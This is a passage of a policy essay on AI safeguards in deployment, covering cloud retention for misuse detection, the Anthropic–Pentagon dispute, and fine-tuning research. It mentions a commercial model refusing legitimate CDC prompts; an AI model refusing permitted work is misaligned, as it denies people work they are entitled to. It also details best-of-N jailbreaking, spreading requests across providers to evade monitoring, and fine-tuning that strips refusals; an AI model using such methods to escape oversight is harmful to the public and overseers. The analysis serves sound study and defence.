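Many customers chose a cloud because the developer couldn't see their data there. Securosis argued that AWS had been a neutral party between companies and developers, and that the June rules made Bedrock little more than Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". The rules gave Anthropic access to customers' data, so a business might have had to amend contracts, update its records of who processes personal data and reconsider the legal basis for each use.

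InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called the requirement a "deal breaker". It also quoted someone with health data who had the contract US law requires for sharing that data with AWS, but had no such contract with Anthropic. A hospital in that position could not lawfully use Fable 5 on patient records, even for a harmless purpose.

Securosis was also right to criticise the launch. AWS introduced the sharing setting with the models, and a single command could turn it on for a whole account. According to Securosis, AWS at first published instructions for turning it on but not for blocking it across an organisation. AWS published a guide to blocking it on 7 July, four weeks after the launch. But the harm was limited because the setting affected only models that required sharing, so turning it on did not expose a company's Opus 4.8 conversations to Anthropic.

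Securosis's warning about American law is less convincing. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad, and Securosis feared that Anthropic would hand over customers' data. But AWS is also an American company, so the data was already within the law's reach. Sharing it with Anthropic did give the authorities a second company to ask, but that is a much smaller change than exposing the data to the law for the first time.

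### What developers can detect with stored data

Anthropic wants stored data partly to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If a safeguard independently blocks 99.5% of variations, an attacker who tries 300 has a 78% chance of at least one success. But about 298 of those attempts would produce a flag, so AWS could detect the attack without storing prompts by counting flags per account.

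Counting flags doesn't work against an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that catching such attacks requires storing data for a meaningful period so that the company's systems can connect activity across sessions and accounts. Thirty days of records would cover all of a three-week campaign, but only about a third of a three-month one at any one time, unless the system had flagged earlier parts and kept them for longer.

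Stored data can also protect the customer. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If an accounting firm's account is suddenly used to probe other companies' networks, only someone who knows how the account is normally used would notice the change.

These arguments justify keeping records, but they don't show that the developer has to be the one to read them. If AWS has equally good detection software, it can compare requests within its own cloud as well as Anthropic can. The developer's advantage is that it could combine data from several clouds. Suppose each company reviews a customer after five suspicious requests, and an attacker makes four on AWS's Bedrock, four on Google Cloud and four through Anthropic's own API. No company would review the attacker,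 despite 12 suspicious requests in total.

### Review without the developer's staff

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September, tries to keep monitoring records while letting the customer hold them. Anthropic says it designed the programme with more than 100 companies and the three big cloud providers. Customers can choose to store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys and use fully automated review. Software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

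This answers most of the customers' objections. A bank's records stay on systems it already audits, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Wells Fargo, a bank that helped design the programme, said it keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic charges nothing for the programme, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

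The programme enforces the terms well when the customer is a victim. If a thief uses a bank's key or an employee misuses the bank's account, the flag goes to bank staff who want to stop it. They can also tell quickly whether the work is legitimate, so they can dismiss false flags faster than an outsider could.

Sending flags to the customer works badly when the customer is the one breaking the rules. Managers who ordered the misuse would learn that the software had detected it, and they might change their methods. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a flag. Restricting eligibility reduces this risk, since a large, closely regulated bank is less likely to run a hacking operation than an unknown company with a new account. The programme therefore relies on vetting customers to make up for what the developer can't see.

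Customer-held encryption keys involve a similar compromise. They protect the records from thieves and from curious staff at the cloud company or the developer, but the customer must let detection software read the records for monitoring to work. If the customer withdrew the key, monitoring would end, and a developer such as Anthropic would have to decide whether to withdraw the model. It would at least have a clear reason to act, without needing to prove what the customer had asked the model.

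The temporary exemption is weaker than the programme it leads to, because nobody can search past traffic that was never stored. Until the new storage is ready, eligible companies can use Fable without having their prompts or answers retained. The classifiers still screen each request, and Anthropic may withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse, but it is less likely to find any without those records. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, since companies without the exemption must still accept 30 days' retention. CX Today also advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. A developer might be able to keep counts of flags and still promise not to store any text.

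Cloud companies and developers could also share threat indicators instead of conversations. AWS might tell Anthropic that a particular account had repeatedly tried a known jailbreak, or Anthropic might send AWS a description of a new attack to look for. This would help with the attacker who spreads 12 requests over three services if the companies shared something that identified the customer, such as a company registration number. The anonymised metrics of April would not have been enough. But if companies share names, an innocent penetration tester who triggers many flags on one service could lose access to all of them. The companies could limit this harm by treating a shared name as a reason to investigate and each deciding for itself whether to ban the customer.

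### The cloud company as seller and enforcer

A cloud company has commercial reasons to be lenient. A customer that spends $1 million a year on Claude might spend $20 million on the cloud company's storage and computing, and may move all of that spending elsewhere if the cloud company suspends its account over another firm's usage policy. Misuse may also damage the developer's reputation more than the cloud company's, because news stories tend to name the model.

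Under AWS's published procedure, when its systems find a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask for information, and it may suspend customers who don't comply or don't respond. This works well when someone has stolen a customer's key, because the email reaches the real owner. But if a criminal opened the account, the email warns the criminal, who may have time to finish what they were doing or move to another account.

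Cloud companies also have reasons to enforce developers' terms strictly. AWS has its own policies to uphold, and it needs developers to keep supplying their best models. Anthropic used this leverage in 2026 to make retention and human review a condition of offering Fable through a cloud, and AWS accepted even though the condition upset customers. Amazon also acted against its short-term interest as a seller when its researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal in June.

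Published rules show what a cloud company may do, but they are poor evidence of how often it acts. AWS proved that it can cut off a model when it withdrew Fable 5, but it did so for every customer and after a government order. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 is closer to enforcement against individual offenders, but that group was using other customers' accounts. Better evidence would be a case in which a cloud company suspended a paying customer solely for breaking a developer's usage policy. To judge whether cloud companies enforce such policies reliably, outsiders would need to know how many customers each company had warned and suspended under them, and how many violations it had missed that the developer later found.

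## Military and classified use that the developer cannot see

When a commercial cloud company runs a model, the developer may not see the prompts, but it can still have a customer suspended or the model withdrawn. On a classified military network, it may be unable to do either. A military customer is also much more powerful than the developer and can keep its use of the model secret.

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir, a data analysis company, on Amazon's servers. Palantir's system was approved for information classified up to "secret". Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for these customers to allow, for example, legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its terms still barred them from using Claude to design or deploy weapons, spread disinformation, censor people, conduct domestic surveillance or mount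 malicious cyberattacks.

Anthropic later relaxed the terms further. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two remaining bans covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests than the commercial one.

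### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also believed that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not have satisfied it.

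The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations its product could support. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

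Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formal on 3 March, and the department's technology chief then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March an under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

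### What Anthropic could see and stop

Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded in April in a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). According to Axios, the company argued that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model.

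Anthropic gave the details in a declaration to the district court in California, where it had brought a parallel case. The company supplies a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the department and its cloud providers test it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, it has to train a new model, which must go through the same approval. The California court found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. According to S&P Global, the government also conceded at a hearing in March that it had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way.

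This evidence is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic could sabotage an operation, but it also means the company couldn't enforce its own terms. In June Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to Fable 5 in one evening to comply with an export order. It could not have done the same on a Pentagon network, even if it had learned that soldiers were breaking both bans. The court described the terms as "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

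A model's trained refusals still work on a closed network because they are part of the weights. They can also affect government customers. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

But refusals are poorly suited to enforcing these two bans. Surveillance is "mass" surveillance if an agency watches many people, but each request may concern only one of them. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers. If an analyst asks Claude to rank possible targets, the ranking may go to an officer who studies each one or straight to a drone, and Claude would have to rely on the analyst to say which.

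Anthropic could also ask its partners how they were using Claude. A developer that can't read the logs has few other ways to learn whether a customer is keeping to its terms, but asking became part of the case against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Parloff's live account of the July hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), reports that a government lawyer argued that no company executive had any business questioning how the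 department used the technology.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the two bans had been in place for years, and that the Pentagon had given the company a high-level security clearance in that time.

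The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority held that the law doesn't require bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The absence of a kill switch wasn't decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority said the department couldn't use systems "trapped in amber".

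This argument about future versions is better than the original one about remote interference. A government lawyer told Lin that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it was made to specification, but can't inspect a model that way. The Pentagon's tests could miss a guardrail that activates only in rare circumstances, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed, whatever the developer's motives. The CDC's experience showed that a guardrail can hinder legitimate work.

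However, the same is true of every supplier's models, and the Pentagon has not excluded them all. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a real saboteur would accept whatever terms the Pentagon wanted and then tamper with the model, instead of publicly refusing two uses. That argument is persuasive about sabotage, but less so about the risk that a model will refuse tasks, because a company that openly objects to a use gives its customer some reason to expect that its next model will resist that use.

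The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation. The majority's reading also makes technical enforcement legally dangerous. A developer that trains its models to refuse prohibited uses may look like a greater risk than one that relies on a written ban, because only the trained refusal can stop the product from working.

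Lin's ruling removed one designation, but the other still allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude. The government said in July that the department would finish removing Claude by 30 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

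### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI argued that it could enforce them better than developers that relied mainly on usage policies.

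| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models, as OpenAI describes the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't access | Only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones |
| Technical safeguards | Trained refusals, fixed until the next version | Trained refusals, plus classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Who can check how the Pentagon uses it | The Pentagon and its contractors | Also OpenAI, through its classifiers and security-cleared staff |
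| What the developer can do about a breach | Object, sue or withhold the next version | Also block requests, or end the contract and the service |

If the arrangement works as described, it gives OpenAI much of what Anthropic lacked. OpenAI's systems could compare many requests over time, which is the most plausible way to detect mass surveillance, and its staff could ask questions from inside the project. OpenAI said it would be able to "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines.

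Outsiders have little evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards on military use work. OpenAI did not say how many of the prompts its staff can read, or what they may tell colleagues who lack clearance. A classifier can't easily distinguish lawful surveillance from forbidden surveillance, because an analyst may type the same request for both. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and described much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging as lies. Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his judgment is weak evidence without the technical details.

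### Whether "all lawful purposes" leaves the red lines any force

OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes" and then lists limits. A limit narrows that permission only if it forbids an otherwise lawful use. Judging by the contract language OpenAI has published, the limit on surveillance may do this, but the limits on weapons and automated decisions mostly don't.

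OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause doesn't forbid the use. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require a human's approval. Both clauses give OpenAI grounds to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks existing rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself.

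OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites one Pentagon directive by date, 25 January 2023, as requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that this means whatever its policy is at the time.

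OpenAI's refusal to put models on devices is a stronger safeguard against autonomous weapons. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after losing its radio link, but less so for a weapon that receives its targets over a working connection.

The original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied that limit to existing legal authorities. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. This could prohibit some lawful surveillance, because an agency can sometimes buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security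 Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

Even this wording is open to dispute. The new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The clause also bans only intentional surveillance, so it would not clearly prevent an agency from "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which Anthropic had worried about.

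OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Terminating has looked riskier since September, because a supplier that cuts off a military system, even for a good reason, is denying the system's function in the ordinary sense of the words. OpenAI could cite its contractual right to terminate, but the D.C. Circuit has not said whether that would be a sufficient defense.

### The strike on a school in Minab

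The Pentagon was still using Claude when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. The military's systems included Palantir's Maven, which helps select targets and reportedly ran Claude at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that the military said humans made the final decisions.

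A strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Amodei said in June, according to The Next Web, that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

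It has not been established that Claude played any part in the strike on the school. It may not have been used for that target, it may have summarised old intelligence accurately, or it may have recommended the building to an officer who approved the strike without checking. Even the last case would probably not have broken Anthropic's terms, since a human made the decision. However, a hurried approval provides little of the oversight that the ban on autonomous warfare was meant to preserve.

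Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare but had allowed it to support human decisions. To know whether Claude was reliable enough for that supporting role, Anthropic would need to learn when the model had contributed to a mistake. Buhl and colleagues' idea of a safety case as a living document depends on this kind of information. More than three months after the strike, Amodei couldn't say whether Claude had been involved.

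## Fine-tuning a model out of its stated scope

The Pentagon approves each new version of Claude separately, because more training can change how a model behaves. Customers can also make new versions by fine-tuning a model on their own data. For example, a law firm might train one on its old contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. The developer's safety evidence is about the model it tested, but the firm now runs a different one. Whether the evidence still applies depends on what the training changed, and often nobody has checked.

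Some developers offer fine-tuning on their own servers, where the customer uploads examples and the developer trains and hosts the new model. The developer can screen the examples, test the result and monitor its use. People who have downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune them on their own machines without the developer seeing the data or the result.

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. Others remove them by accident while customising the model for ordinary work, and would usually restore them if they knew.

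### How long defences against deliberate removal last

Refusal training works by adjusting the weights, so further training can undo it. Researchers showed in 2023 that short fine-tuning runs on harmful examples could make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. Others have since developed defences that alter a model before release, so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. Some proved fragile. Two early ones, RepNoise and TAR, looked much weaker when researchers repeated the attacks with small changes, such as a different random seed.

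Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) against an attacker who trains for longer. They applied each defence to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then trained the defended and undefended models on the same 9,000 harmful requests and answers, going through the set three times. They did this at each of three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

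At 21 points in each run, they scored the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully useful to the person asking). They also gave it 600 questions on general knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker wants the model to stay capable.

All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. The average rise was 0.372, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. Results at that learning rate varied more on the other models.

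| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability (share of questions correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA did frustrate the attacker on two models. After the attack, Qwen3 did about as well as random guessing on four-option questions, so it would be little help with anything. Zephyr stayed nearly harmless, but even before any attack, the defended version scored only 0.425 on the general questions, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much.

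Zloczower and colleagues' explanation is that every defence is designed for a limited attack. Booster, for instance, simulates one harmful training step and trains the model to learn little from it. Other defences keep refusals stable only while the weights stay close to their starting values. The developer must choose the defence before release, so an attacker can later train for enough steps to move the weights beyond the region the defence was built to protect.

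Each combination had only one run, with one set of harmful examples, so the individual figures are rough. VAA on Zephyr might also have failed if the attack had continued longer. But the result is hard to dismiss, because these attackers persisted without ever adapting their method to the defence, and real attackers could do both.

A developer who says that a model resists fine-tuning should state how much fine-tuning it resists, and measure harmfulness well past that point. This resistance delays attackers, as safeguards do in Clymer and colleagues' model. But nobody can repair a copy on an attacker's computer, so the delay helps only if society uses the time, for example to fix vulnerable software.

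### Losing safeguards by accident

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of fine-tuning two small open-weight models on 100 harmless examples of following instructions. The share of harmful requests the models complied with on a standard test rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so a customer who checked only whether the model still did its job might not notice a change. Llama 3.1's score fell by about 14 points.

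Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. It reduced both models' compliance with the harmful requests to 0%, but fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples raised compliance to 85.7% in one of the Llama versions, higher than in the model without the extra training.

LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did much less damage. Llama 3.1 complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples, but with 44.8% after training on 5,000. Many businesses fine-tune with more than 100 examples, so LoRA reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

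*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and treats it as a kind of forgetting. Guo and colleagues have good evidence that their models, at least, had forgotten little. The fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Training on ten examples of refusals brought compliance back to 0%.

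An honest customer, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, could therefore test the model's refusals afterwards and repair them cheaply, if it knows that it should. Both models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. Developers that screen customers' training data may still miss the problem, because a set of examples can contain nothing objectionable and still weaken the safeguards.

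### What a developer can catch on its own servers

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied how well a developer that runs a fine-tuning service can detect an attack before anyone uses the new model. The paper tested detection on OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, using eight known attack methods and five benign datasets. Every example in the attack datasets looked harmless on its own, so ordinary content filters missed them. Some of the resulting models also behaved well on standard safety tests, because they gave harmful answers only to someone who knew how to ask.

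The researchers gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could find something suspicious in the data and then test both models for it. It gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran 20 audits of every model. With the cut-off set so that 1% of audits of innocent jobs raised an alarm, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks. An agent that could only run a standard test of harmful requests detected 19.4%, and one that could only read the training data detected 23.1%.

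Suppose a developer handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of which are attacks. At these rates, the agent would flag five or six of the attacks and about 100 legitimate jobs. Staff could review that many by hand, though they could hardly review every suspicious chat. Some of the false alarms would also be useful, because the agent sometimes flagged legitimate jobs that had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. But four or five attacks would get through, and an attacker whose job failed could try another method from a new account.

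Even if a fine-tuning attack goes undetected, the fine-tuned model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can delete the model if it later notices misuse.

### Leaving the dangerous ability out

A model learns its abilities from training data, so a developer can also remove material on a dangerous subject before training begins, to try to leave little for an attacker to unlock.

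*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A simple program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. One version of the filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the initial training data. In another, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the benign ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers tested the models on related but fairly harmless facts.

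The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general questions and much worse on biological ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Throughout, the filtered models resisted this training better than models protected only by later safety training, whose protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. Filtering therefore protects against accidents much better than a trained refusal does, because ordinary customisation can't uncover facts the model never learned.

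The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they answered well when a question came with a summary of the relevant paper. Adding circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, reduced this ability. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic writing and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to describe a laboratory procedure but not to be abusive. If so, a developer could filter out some biological knowledge but would still need other safeguards against harassment.

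### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot used filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising with more training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in its general data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open release, it removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

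Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. In the company's in-house test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) lists the scores.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
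| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on its predecessor; the filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open model from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it argued that defenders benefit from access too. The filtering served that aim on this test, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher, but it did not make K3.1 Pro safe to give to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations.

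The effect was probably small partly because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program and find out why it crashes already has much of what it needs to exploit the crash. The cuts may also have come too late. K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3, so cuts to its later training could not remove what the base had already learned.

### When a missing ability can come back

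The need for computing power is unlikely to stop anyone who wants to restore an ability. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and an attacker who can manage that could run it for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think gathering comparable material could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That might exhaust the $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' model, but it would be a very small expense for a state.

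The obstacle is smaller for hacking, because security researchers publish a great deal about software flaws and a computer can check whether an exploit works. Someone with K3.1 Pro's weights would also start from 81% and need to restore only the last few points.

Giving a model facts in its context is easier than training it on them, but it may help an attacker less than it seems to, since someone who has the right paper can read it without a model. The questions in the *Deep Ignorance* test were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the results show that the model could find an answer in the text it was given. They show little about whether it could guide a novice through work that the paper leaves unexplained, which would be a better measure of danger.

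A developer that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by leaving sensitive biology out of the model and connecting the model to a database of the missing facts only when a vetted scientist is using it. Anyone who got past the ordinary version's refusals would then learn less from it.

An argument that a downloadable model lacks a dangerous ability should cover what the model can do after determined fine-tuning and with access to relevant documents. A developer can try this itself before release and report what the attempt cost. The result will still be a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since outsiders may find a better method.

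### Who answers for the modified model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a customer who fine-tunes one may become a provider. Article 25, on changing a system's purpose, doesn't settle the question. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. If the customer uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original, the Commission expects the change to be significant enough to make the customer a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that this threshold is only an indicator and that other signs of a significant change could count. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

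Above the threshold, the customer's duties, such as documentation, cover only the modification. If the original was among the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also poses it, and the customer must notify the Commission and meet further safety requirements. A customer who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields, another law firm, puts this at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

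Few fine-tunes come close. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so for a model with N weights and D tokens the compute is about

C ≈ 6 · N · D

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The longest attack used 305 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 0.055% of the original compute, about 600 times less than the 33.3% threshold. These research models are probably too small for the rules to cover, but the percentage would be even lower for most commercial models. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tuned it on 100 examples, totalling 150,000 tokens counting repeats, the fine-tuning would use about 33 million times less compute than the threshold.

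Fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most of a model's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment, while fine-tuning on 305 million tokens failed to restore the missing biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a modification weakens a model's safeguards. It is a better measure of whether somebody has effectively built a new model, and using it spares thousands of small firms from paperwork over harmless changes.

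Orrick finds that the guidelines don't specify who is responsible when a modification falls below the threshold. They seem to imply that the original provider is, unless the customer markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require customers to tell the provider what they have changed, so a provider could be responsible for a model it has never seen. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, allow audits and limit what customers may modify. This can work with business customers but is poorly suited to open-weight release, because a developer can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models if its licence restricts modification. The Commission does allow reasonable restrictions aimed at serious risks. The guidelines also leave open whether many small modifications by one company are counted together.

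### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

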